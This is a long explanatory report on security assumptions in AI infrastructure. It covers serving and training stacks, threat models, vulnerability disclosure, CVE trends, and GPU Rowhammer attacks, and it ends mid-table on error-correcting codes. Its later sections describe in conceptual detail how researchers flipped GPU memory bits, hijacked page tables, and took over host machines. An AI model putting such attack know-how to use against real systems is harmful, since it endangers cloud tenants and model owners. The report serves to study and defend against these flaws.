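# Security vulnerabilities of AI infrastructure and the assumptions behind them

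## What AI infrastructure consists of and what is assumed about it

AI infrastructure is the equipment, software and supplies used to train AI models and run them for customers. It includes specialised chips and their memory, servers, networks, cloud software, model files, training data, and buildings with power and cooling. Different companies make and run these parts, and each relies on the others' work without being able to inspect much of it. For example, a cloud customer cannot practically inspect the memory chips that hold its data, so it assumes that they work.

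A security assumption is something a system's safety depends on but the system does not check. The easiest way to find such assumptions is to trace a task through the infrastructure.

### One chatbot request

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text travels over the internet to serving software in a data centre. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how one popular open-source serving program handles it. An API server receives the text from the network and splits it into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A second process, the engine core, schedules the request among the others waiting and sends the work to worker processes, one for each accelerator. Accelerators are chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for drawing images.

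By this time the workers have loaded the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, while one Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the weights are split across sixteen GPUs, each holds about 50 gigabytes of them and has about 30 left for everything else.

GPUs produce a language model's answer in two phases, as *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) explains. During prefill, they process the whole prompt in parallel. During decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading all the model's weights from memory for each token. To avoid repeating earlier work, they also keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far. The cache grows with the conversation and can reach tens of gigabytes for a single session. The GPUs compute it from the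 user's words, so anyone who can observe it may learn something about those words. The hardware often serves many tenants, which are customers who share a cloud provider's hardware or network, and *LLMs in Cloud* lists prompts leaking between tenants among the hazards of sharing memory and caches.

While the service runs, GPU memory holds both the model's weights, which are the company's most valuable file, and users' private text. The weights are probably the easier target. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising the weights' layout in memory, they stay there as long as the service is up, in large continuous blocks that the chip reads in a predictable order.

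Several more layers lie between the serving program and the hardware. The program often runs in a container, a software package that the operating system keeps separate from others on the same machine. The provider may put the container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs virtual machines and keeps them separate. Containers need extra software to reach a GPU, and Nvidia supplies it as the Nvidia Container Toolkit. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, came to study that toolkit after observing that GPUs are the one component all AI providers have in common.

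Firmware is software that sits on a device itself, beneath the operating system, and a server has a lot of it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) examines 25 companies that rent out GPUs and describes two of the devices in their hardware. One is a management controller, which lets staff administer the server remotely. The other is Nvidia's BlueField network card, which has its own processor cores, memory and copy of Linux. A server with both contains at least three computers, only one of which the customer normally deals with.

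### One training run

Training uses the same kinds of parts in larger numbers and for weeks at a time. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents in unusual detail the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPUs, helped operate the training cluster. The cluster had 63 servers with eight Nvidia B200s each, or 504 GPUs in all. Sixty servers were for training and three were spares.

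Training repeats one step many times. Each GPU processes a portion of the data and computes how the weights should change to predict that data better. The GPUs then pool their results and all apply the same change. Every GPU waits for the pooled result, so one slow server delays the others. The results travel between GPUs in the same server over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, and between servers over InfiniBand, a fast network. Storage and management traffic use physically separate networks.

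The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, so that a crash does not force the run to start over. Lablup recorded 406 bursts of checkpoint saving in 55 days. Each complete checkpoint includes the weights at that point, so a thief who can read the storage system can steal them without access to a GPU.

In the same cluster, an assumption failed without any attack. Tests on two to four servers had gone well, which gave reason to expect that a large run would too, but at around 60 servers the storage system became a bottleneck. Five organisations shared the monitoring data, and according to Lablup none of them could have isolated the cause alone.

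Developers gather much of their training data from the public web, in quantities that no team could read, and the training software takes in whatever the files contain. The building is also a layer of the infrastructure. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for guarding highly valuable models, asks for entrance vestibules that stop people from slipping in behind an employee, shielding against stray radio signals, and conditioned power. It covers the security of the machines separately, since physical barriers do little to stop someone who comes in over the network.

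### What there is to protect

Security specialists sort possible harms into three categories, one of which is loss of confidentiality. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define confidentiality in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* as the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. For an AI company, the most obvious loss of confidentiality is the theft of model weights, which represent billions of dollars in training investment according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The owner may not notice the theft, because a thief only needs to copy the weights.

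Integrity is the absence of unauthorised alterations. Someone who changes a model's weights could, in principle, make it give bad advice on one subject and behave normally on all others. Availability is readiness for correct service. A chatbot loses it when an attacker or a power cut stops the servers.

One careless decision can compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes how an inference server (a machine that runs a finished model for users) without a login allows an attacker to copy the model, poison it, or use up the expensive computing time that paying customers need. The three goals can also conflict, because extra checkpoints improve availability but give attackers more copies to steal.

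### Threat models and trust boundaries

No system can withstand every attacker, so designers write a threat model that states who may attack, with what access and resources, and what must be protected. The *Threat Modeling Project* of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends including a list of assumptions that people can check or challenge later as threats change. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives sample assumptions, such as "We assume that cloud computing services are inherently trustworthy," and advises validating each one and working out what happens if it is wrong.

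A trust boundary separates parts of a system that trust each other from parts that do not. Microsoft's examples include virtual machines and containers, and it warns that data crossing a boundary may need checking or blocking. Designers choose where to put the boundary, and two approaches to protecting weights in use place it differently. *CloakLM* trusts the server's operating system, drivers and serving software, and distrusts the physical hardware and everything outside the serving system. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* draws a much tighter boundary around the accelerator, which is supposed to protect the model even if an attacker already controls the server. A defence that is sound under *CloakLM*'s threat model could therefore fail completely under the standard's.

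"Trust" here means "accepted dependence", a definition from Avižienis and colleagues that leaves open whether the acceptance is wise. Drawing a trust boundary on a diagram does not commit anyone to defending it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* quotes a description of Microsoft's practice in which a "security boundary" is a trust boundary that the company has robustly defended over a long period. The post objects that a company should commit to any boundary it defines, and should publicly abandon the boundary if it proves no good. The distinction matters to a customer who rents a container, because the container is a trust boundary but may not be a security boundary.

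A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule, and a CVE is its entry in the public catalogue of such flaws. The catalogue's definition of a vulnerability, which NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page reproduces, covers weaknesses in the logic of software and hardware that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits them. This definition can leave out serious operator mistakes, so there may be no CVE when an operator connects a correctly working program to the wrong network.

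### Faults and attacks

Computers fail even when nobody attacks them. According to Lablup, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers deal with such faults statistically, by measuring how often a part fails and adding spares until the combined risk is small. If two independent copies of a file each have a one in a thousand chance of going bad, the chance that both do is one in a million.

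That calculation is useless if someone is trying to corrupt both copies. An attacker who can alter the first copy can often alter the second in the same way, and then the chance of losing both is close to one. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare security work to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment." Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which only has to cope with random errors and mistakes.

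One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows how long a security flaw can stay hidden if accidents are the only test. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The PIN was not linked to the account number, so a criminal with card-writing equipment was able to put another customer's account number on his own card, type his own PIN, and withdraw the other customer's money. Random damage to a strip would almost never produce a valid account number next to a working PIN, so the system could have run for decades without an accident exposing the flaw.

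*AEG* (2026), a design for running AI accelerators without a conventional operating system, protects network messages with a 32-bit checksum called CRC-32. The sender computes a short number from the message, and the receiver computes it again and compares. A randomly scrambled message has about a one in four billion chance of passing. But the formula is public and uses no secret key, so anyone who deliberately alters a message can compute a matching checksum. *AEG* says it leaves out encryption and authentication because both take time or computing power and require someone to manage keys. That tradeoff is reasonable on a private network, but on a shared one the design depends on the assumption that nobody tampers with messages.

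An accident and an attack may involve the same physics. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a person who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that break the software's security. A failed cooling fan might cause similar errors. A low measured error rate is therefore good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about attacks, so researchers have to test an assumption by trying to break it.

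### Why assumptions accumulate

Many of the assumptions in AI infrastructure were true when engineers first made them. Graphics chips began in personal computers, where one person ran one game, so there was little reason to protect one owner's programs from each other. Data centres now rent the same kind of chip to strangers, and sharing a chip saves money. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) describes the options for sharing Nvidia chips. Programs can take turns, so a fault in one does not spread. They can run side by side on fixed slices of the chip, which the hardware keeps separate. They can also run side by side in a shared context, a common record of the chip's working state, where an error in one program can crash them all. One owner running several programs might accept that risk, but two rival companies should not, even though the evidence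 here concerns crashes and not spying.

vLLM's *Security* page warns that traffic between the machines of a multi-machine installation is insecure by default. One reason is that vLLM links processes using features of PyTorch, a library that underlies much AI software. These features include no authorisation, for performance reasons. They also send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers intend them for internal networks only. But vLLM uses them even on a single machine, where by default one of them listens on every network connection the machine has, so an operator who never meant to link several machines can end up relying on a private network that does not exist.

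The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the organisation that sets web standards, lists four responses to a threat: eliminating it, reducing it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. Transferring a risk works only if the other party knows they are responsible for it. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that exposed AI servers are the predictable result of software that presumes a trusted network and leaves isolation to the operator. It cites a survey of 320,102 language-model services on the public internet in which authentication was widely absent. The survey shows that a great many operators expose services without authentication, but not what share of all operators do so, because it counted only services that outsiders could reach.

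The BlueField card is a clear example of a product whose users have changed. Nanos and colleagues explain that in the card's default mode, Nvidia's threat model treats the server's administrator as trusted. But GPU clouds often rent out whole servers with full administrator rights, which makes the administrator the same tenant the provider uses the card to contain. Nvidia offers a stricter mode, but the provider has to select it.

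Each of these choices was defensible on its own, but the risks add up when a system combines them. If a service depended on eight independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be about 66%. These percentages are illustrative, and real assumptions are seldom independent, but the eight below are found across the layers of most large AI systems.

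| Assumption | Who relies on it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory keeps what programs wrote to it | Anyone who runs a model, especially on a chip that several tenants share | Weights or other data change without any authorised program changing them |
| The hardware computes correctly | Developers who train on thousands of chips; users of the results | Wrong numbers enter a model or an answer, possibly with no error message |
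| Cloud customers cannot reach one another | Tenants, and providers who sell shared machines | One customer reads or alters another's models, prompts or files |
| Hardware can protect data from the machine's operator | Companies and governments that process secrets on rented machines | The operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers, reads weights and conversations |
| Firmware and chips are genuine and unmodified | Data centre owners, and every tenant who takes over a used server | Someone controls the machine from beneath the operating system, where reinstalling software may not help |
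| AI software and downloaded model files are harmless | Developers who build on public code and models | An outsider's code runs inside the developer's own systems |
| Training data contains no planted material | Model developers and everyone who uses their models | The model learns behaviour that an outsider chose |
| Data centres and their supplies stay available | Businesses and public services that depend on AI; developers in the middle of a training run | Services stop, training stalls, and replacement parts may take months to arrive |

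## How vulnerability analysis tests an assumption

Vulnerability analysis means searching a system for flaws before an attacker exploits them. Vendors, security companies, universities and some customers do it, and they follow roughly the same steps whether the target is a memory chip or the software that serves a chatbot.

### From an assumption to a proof of concept

The assumption that cloud customers cannot reach one another is too vague to test. A testable claim includes a threat model, particular hardware and settings, and a specific guarantee. An example is "A customer with full control of one container, on a server with a given version of the container software and default settings, cannot change the server's own files." If a researcher breaks out of the container only after switching off a default protection, the result does not disprove this claim, which covers only the default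 settings.

The next step is to find what enforces the claim. In this example, the core of the operating system and the program that sets up each container enforce it. Sometimes the search ends here because nothing enforces the claim. For instance, vLLM's unencrypted traffic is safe only on a private network that the operator may never have set up.

If there is an enforcing mechanism, researchers look for the places where it is most likely to fail. With containers, one such place is setup, when a program with wide powers over the server handles files that the customer chose. Anthropic (2026) lists such a flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, on a dashboard of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found. A link hidden among the container's files could redirect a write onto the server's own filesystem. The example claim above was therefore false for the affected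 versions of runc.

Researchers then build a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. At this stage, they find that many suspected flaws can't be. For example, a program may mishandle an oversized number, but an earlier check may stop any such number from reaching it. A careful demonstration also harms nobody. Nanos and colleagues, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, owned both tenants when they showed that one cloud tenant could run code on another's system.

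### Disclosure, patches and retesting

Researchers usually tell the vendor privately and set a date on which they will publish, which gives the vendor time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. According to Nanos and colleagues, 90 days is standard. They gave the cloud providers they tested 90 days, and none needed longer. Nanos and colleagues criticise the chipmaker AMD for holding one researcher to a 124-day embargo, a period of agreed silence, and for changing its reward rules afterwards to avoid paying $10,000.

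Embargoes can also include selected customers. Nvidia tells cloud providers enrolled in one of its programmes about unpublished flaws so that they can prepare patches in advance. But AI may be making this secrecy less useful. When a new model becomes available to everyone at once, several people are likely to find the same bug with it in the same week. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, has called handling AI-found bugs on a private list "a waste of time for everybody."

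Anthropic tries to keep its findings secret while staying accountable for them. Before it tells the software's maintainers about a flaw, it publishes a hash of the finding, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company has not altered them.

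A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to make this comparison faster. Users who delay installing a patch are then in more danger than they were before its release. A count of released patches therefore overstates how many users are safe.

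In the last step, researchers rerun the proof of concept against the patched version and then vary the attack, since a hasty patch may block only the exact input in the report. A repeated attack that fails is stronger evidence that the patch works than a vendor's written confirmation.

### What each method can show

A configuration audit compares a system's software versions and settings with a list of known problems. The free audit tool from Nanos and colleagues runs in a few minutes from an ordinary customer's account. It can find a server that lacks an important update, but it cannot find unpublished flaws or inspect parts of the system that the customer cannot access.

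In a penetration test, hired specialists attack a running system within agreed limits. They are good at combining mistakes that an audit might rate as minor, such as a forgotten password on one machine and an overly broad permission on another. A clean result shows only that one team did not get in with the time and access it had. The result may also no longer apply if the system changes the following week.

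Reverse engineering means figuring out how a product works from the finished chip or program, without the designer's documents. It is often the only way to study firmware or a vendor's closed drivers, and it can reveal functions the manual leaves out. But it is slow, so researchers usually cover a small part of one version and can say little about the rest.

In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer automatically feeds the target millions of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so it is easy to confirm. But a fuzzer detects only the kinds of failure it was built to check for. If a server sends one customer's file to another without crashing, an ordinary fuzzer will miss the error.

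Formal proof is the only one of these methods that can cover every possible input. Analysts describe a program or protocol mathematically and prove that it has some property, for instance that it never reads outside its own memory. The result applies to the real system only if the description matches it. When analysts prove something about software, they normally assume that the processor calculates correctly and that memory keeps its contents, so security researchers have to test those assumptions separately.

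AI models can now do much of the work of a human bug-hunter, including reading source code, guessing where it might fail, and writing tests to check. Many of the bugs on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors of the kind fuzzers find. Others probably wouldn't crash anything, such as a bug that lets attackers log in to the chat program Rocket.Chat as an administrator and one that lets them forge certificates that the encryption library wolfSSL would accept. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities let an attacker run code remotely.

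Finding bugs is now much faster than checking and fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of 629 patches.

The 94.2% figure probably does not apply to all the bugs. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* cites a warning that the reviewed bugs in an earlier batch were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic also counts a bug as confirmed if it is real but outside the project's threat model, even though the maintainer may never fix it. Maintainers can be much stricter. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a common tool for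 transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has persistently criticised Anthropic's programme, but the curl figures still show how much a model's reports can differ from what maintainers accept as vulnerabilities.

### How much a failed attack proves

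One working attack is enough to refute a general claim. If a system's makers say that no tenant can read another's memory, and one tenant reads another's under the stated conditions, the claim is false, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones, and their strength depends on how likely the attacker was to find a flaw. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If her team would find such a flaw 30% of the time and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 41% (0.35 divided by 0.85). If the team would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 9%. In practice nobody knows the detection rate well, and it can change quickly. Intel 471, a threat intelligence company, describes tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts.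 Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times under similar conditions, so the earlier failures mostly reflected the limits of the earlier model.

Years of safe use are weak evidence that software is secure. Nanos and colleagues mention a bug, recently found by Google's Chrome team, that had allowed code to escape the browser's protective sandbox for 13 years.

For random failures there is a more precise answer, known as the rule of three. Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

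(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times daily.

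The rule works only if the trials resemble real use, and they don't when an attacker chooses the inputs. Imagine a chip that leaks its secrets when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so 3,000 random tests, or even three trillion, would almost certainly miss it. The engineer's bound of 0.1% would be correct for random inputs, but an attacker who knows the number can send it on purpose and succeed every time.

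### Can anyone show that a defence is unnecessary?

No test can establish that a system is secure, so no test can establish that it would be secure without a particular defence. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) applies this point to any claim that a measure is necessary, meaning that every system without it is insecure. To refute such a claim, a critic would need a system that lacks the measure and is secure. But "secure" means that nothing bad will ever happen, and nobody can observe that. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This does not refute the advice to use longer passwords, because someone might guess his tomorrow.

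The list of recommended defences can grow as new attacks are found, but no observation can show that a defence is unnecessary. Herley thinks this leads to waste, and sometimes to advice that nobody could follow. For example, a person who chose a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that security is a matter of degree, so one can still compare how secure two things are. Herley's paper anticipates this objection. If people with and without a security measure fare equally well, its supporters can always explain why. They can say that the measure is like lifeboats, which help only when a ship sinks, or that attackers may have found an easier way in for now. They can also say that the attack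 is too rare for the benefit to show. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit.

A formal proof can show that a defence is sufficient if the proof's assumptions hold, but not that the defence is necessary. A successful attack will expose a wrong assumption that attackers cannot do something. But no event will reveal that attackers lack an ability they were assumed to have, so the unnecessary defence stays.

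Others hope for general laws that would predict how a design choice affects security. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) attributes this proposal to Schneider. Such laws might let defenders rank their measures. But in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found no consensus on what a science of security should look like.

Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. This is hard for advice to the public, since nobody can arrange for criminals to attack two matched groups of users. It is much easier for infrastructure, because researchers can run the same attack on two servers that are identical except that only one has the defence. If the attack succeeds on both or fails on both, the defence made no difference to that attack on that hardware. The experiment cannot show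 whether anyone will attempt the attack outside a laboratory, or whether the defence would stop a different attack, so Herley's argument still applies to the broader claim that every operator needs the defence.

### What CVE counts can and cannot show

If AI has made flaws much easier to find, the public catalogue of CVEs should be growing faster. In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues looked for this increase by counting CVEs per quarter in five packages that AI companies depend on: Nvidia's GPU driver, its CUDA programming software, PyTorch, and the container tools Kubernetes and Docker. They found no clear rise. Results for the Linux kernel were mixed and not statistically significant.

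The analysts did find an effect in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Compared with a control group, members published significantly more CVEs than a year earlier. The result held when the analysts changed the control group.

The analysts were still suspicious of the result. Members have a reason to publicise large numbers of fixes, because membership is good advertising. The analysts also admitted to "a trash can full of tests" that had shown no effect. Twenty independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. CVEs in Nvidia's and AMD's wider AI software had surged too, but the analysts thought the simplest explanation was that this software was changing quickly and had more users. Some of the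 new bugs might also have come from AI-written code.

Other analysts had similar doubts. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) found that CVE publications from January to April were 46% above forecast, almost entirely because two organisations had started publishing far more. A CVE exists only when one of several hundred authorised bodies decides to issue it. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found a measurable recent acceleration in only 24 of the 100 most prolific of these bodies.

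By late November, the overall increase in CVEs was clear. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,223 published that month, against an average of about 4,000 a month in 2025. Those rated high or critical rose from about 1,600 a month to about 8,000, so minor bugs alone do not explain the growth. An earlier Epoch AI analysis (2026) covered only 21 established organisations, such as Microsoft and Linux, to exclude less reliable sources. Their high and critical CVEs reached about 2,500 in July, five times the record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 30 November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed rising CVE counts among the signs of "the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity." Three months earlier, the same firm had been unable to rule out that nothing had changed in most of its statistics.

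The August finding about five packages may still have been correct. A single package has few CVEs in a quarter, so even a substantial increase can be hard to distinguish from random variation. The total had also begun to level off by November, when it was only 1% higher than in October.

The cause of the rise is less clear. VulnCheck could credit only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. That figure is probably a poor measure of AI's contribution, since it leaves out other companies' models and the many flaws that never get a CVE. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified through Project Glasswing by October, more than all the CVEs published in the first eleven months of the year. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, and that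 greater interest in finding bugs may explain some of the rest.

Some entries in vulnerability databases describe flaws that do not exist. The software company JFrog checked 55 CVEs from one online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The invented entries had still reached the US government's vulnerability database. According to Risky Bulletin, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, has meanwhile stopped adding its own details to most entries.

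A rising count is therefore good evidence that people are finding and reporting more flaws, but poor evidence that software has become less safe. A package with no CVEs may be sound, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it. Attacks have increased more slowly than disclosures. Greig reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is an annual pace about two-thirds higher. The 2026 figure equals roughly one in 400 of the CVEs Epoch AI counted for the same months, although Google could count only attacks that somebody noticed.

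## Whether chip memory keeps what was written to it

Programmers assume that a number stored in memory will be unchanged when a program reads it back. AI depends heavily on this because a model's weights stay in GPU memory for as long as a service runs. Radiation and worn parts occasionally flip a stored bit, but attackers can also flip bits deliberately with a technique called Rowhammer. The attacker reads rows of memory many times in quick succession until a bit changes in a neighbouring row that the attacker is not allowed to access. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers used Rowhammer on Nvidia GPUs to defeat one protection after another.

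### How a memory cell holds a bit

Almost all computers and GPUs use DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Each capacitor is paired with a transistor to form a cell, and the transistor connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip when a control wire switches the transistor on. Thousands of cells share a control wire and form a row. To read any cell, the chip has to open the whole row and copy its contents into a buffer. It has to close that row before opening another in the same bank (a block of rows).

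The capacitors leak, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly by restoring its charge. For GDDR6, the graphics memory in many workstation GPUs, the standard allows at most 32 milliseconds between refreshes. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured about 23 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a popular workstation card, in *GPUHammer*. The memory therefore keeps its data only if no cell gains or loses enough charge between refreshes to flip its bit.

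Rowhammer makes cells gain or lose charge faster. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes two ways this happens. In one, flaws in the silicon capture electrons while a nearby row is open and release them when it closes. Some drift into a cell in the neighbouring row and lower its voltage, and after enough repetitions a 1 becomes a 0. In the other, the open row's wire pulls electrons out of a cell in the neighbouring row, and some don't return when the open row closes, so a 0 can become a 1. Because of how manufacturers lay out the cells, a single row affects half of its neighbour's cells in the first way and the other half in the second.

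The physics of these bit flips is still partly unsettled. When an attacker hammers the rows on both sides of a victim row, real chips show many flips in both directions, but earlier simulations predicted that flips from 0 to 1 would be rare. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* offers new simulations that fit the measurements. Until now, engineers have had to set their defences mostly by testing chips to see when they fail.

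Those tests show that newer memory is easier to disturb. According to figures that Lin and colleagues collected, the first flips took about 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3 memory, but only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. On the A6000, the first flips took about 12,300. One bank can open a row roughly every 45 billionths of a second, which allows about 500,000 openings between refreshes, far more than an attacker needs.

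Memory makers responded with target row refresh, a circuit that tracks which rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a few rows, apparently 16 per bank on the A6000, so attackers get around it by opening many decoy rows as well. Intel's *Rowhammer*, a review of more than a decade of research, concludes that no single mitigation is a complete solution.

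### Why one bit matters

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in a format called FP16. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent E, and ten give a fraction F. Leaving aside the sign and a few special cases, the value is

2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

The number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, which is 14 in binary, and a fraction of zero. The formula gives 2^(−1), or 0.5. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, which is 30, and the value becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the last fraction bit flips, the value becomes about 0.5005, which hardly matters.

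Most weights in a typical model are smaller than 1. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies all but the very tiniest of these by 65,536. The damage can be even greater in bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, which has eight exponent bits. There the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. A model adds up many products of weights and inputs, so one enormous weight can swamp the others in its sum, and the error then spreads through the rest of the calculation.

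### The first flips in graphics memory

Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014, but until 2025 they had reason to think graphics memory was safe in practice. A GPU takes about four times as long as an ordinary processor to fetch data from memory, which slows the hammering. Its memory also refreshes more often, and Nvidia does not publish which addresses belong to which rows.

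Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto worked out how the memory's rows were laid out from small differences in access time, and made up for the slow memory by using many GPU threads at once. They hammered four banks of an A6000 for 30 hours each and found eight bit flips, at least one in each bank. Though few, these flips refute the assumption that the memory keeps what was written to it.

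They then tested whether so few flips could do any harm. The victim's program ran image-recognition models and took turns with the attacker's program on the same GPU. Both used a popular memory manager that quickly reuses any memory a program gives up, so the attacker could release a block with a known weak cell and wait for the victim's weights to land there. The researchers made up to 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result. A flip in the top exponent bit cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80% to less than 0.1%. The results for four other models were about as bad. Two other flips, in the fraction bits, had almost no effect.

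The experiment depended on conditions that favoured the attacker, including the memory manager and a shared card with error correction switched off. An operator would also notice a model that was wrong 99.9% of the time. But Nvidia confirmed the problem and in July 2025 advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that memory can repair small errors. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from several generations.

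### From the GPU to the host computer

Many operators left ECC off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out workstation cards with ECC disabled by default. One likely reason is that ECC takes up about 6% of the memory on these cards and can slow them by up to 10%. Another is that the only known attack damaged models, which not every GPU user runs.

Three attacks in 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, showed that bit flips could do much more harm by targeting page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Page tables keep one program out of another's data, and Nvidia's GPUs store them in the same memory as everything else. A flip in the attacker's own page table can redirect one of its entries to a location that holds another page table. The attacker can then edit that table like ordinary data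 and reach any location in the GPU's memory. Wan reports in *GeForge* that a single flip is enough.

Lin and colleagues used this access to read secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library and to copy the weights of a language model. They also changed one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, which reduced the accuracy of all five image models they tested to about 0.1%. The change left the models' weights intact, so an operator who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

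A GPU can also read and write the memory of its host, the computer it is plugged into. A component called the IOMMU limits which parts of that memory each device can reach, but only when it is switched on. GDDRHammer and GeForge need it to be off, which is the default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both attacks can then read and change all of the host's memory, which amounts to complete control of the machine.

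GPUBreach took control of the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU worked as designed and confined the GPU to a few areas of memory that it uses to exchange messages with its driver, the program that operates the GPU from the host. But the driver runs with the full powers of the operating system, and it used values from those messages without checking them. By supplying a false message length, the researchers got the driver to overwrite its own data, and from there they gained root access (full administrator control).

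Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU's messages without checking them. The driver's developers had drawn no trust boundary between the driver and the GPU because they assumed that only Nvidia's own trusted components could write those messages. The attack still requires the attacker to know where certain data sits in the operating system's memory, which the researchers assume other known leaks reveal.

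Researchers reported GPUBreach to Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid them a $600 reward. GPUBreach needed ECC to be off, so the July 2025 advice to turn it on still seemed sound.

### How ECC corrects errors, and how it can add one

The simplest code that corrects one flip and detects two stores every bit four times. It records a 0 as 0000 and a 1 as 1111. When the hardware reads the four copies back, it goes by the majority. This is what happens to a stored 0:

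| Flips | Bits in memory | What the hardware does | Value the program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0000 | Nothing | 0, which is correct |
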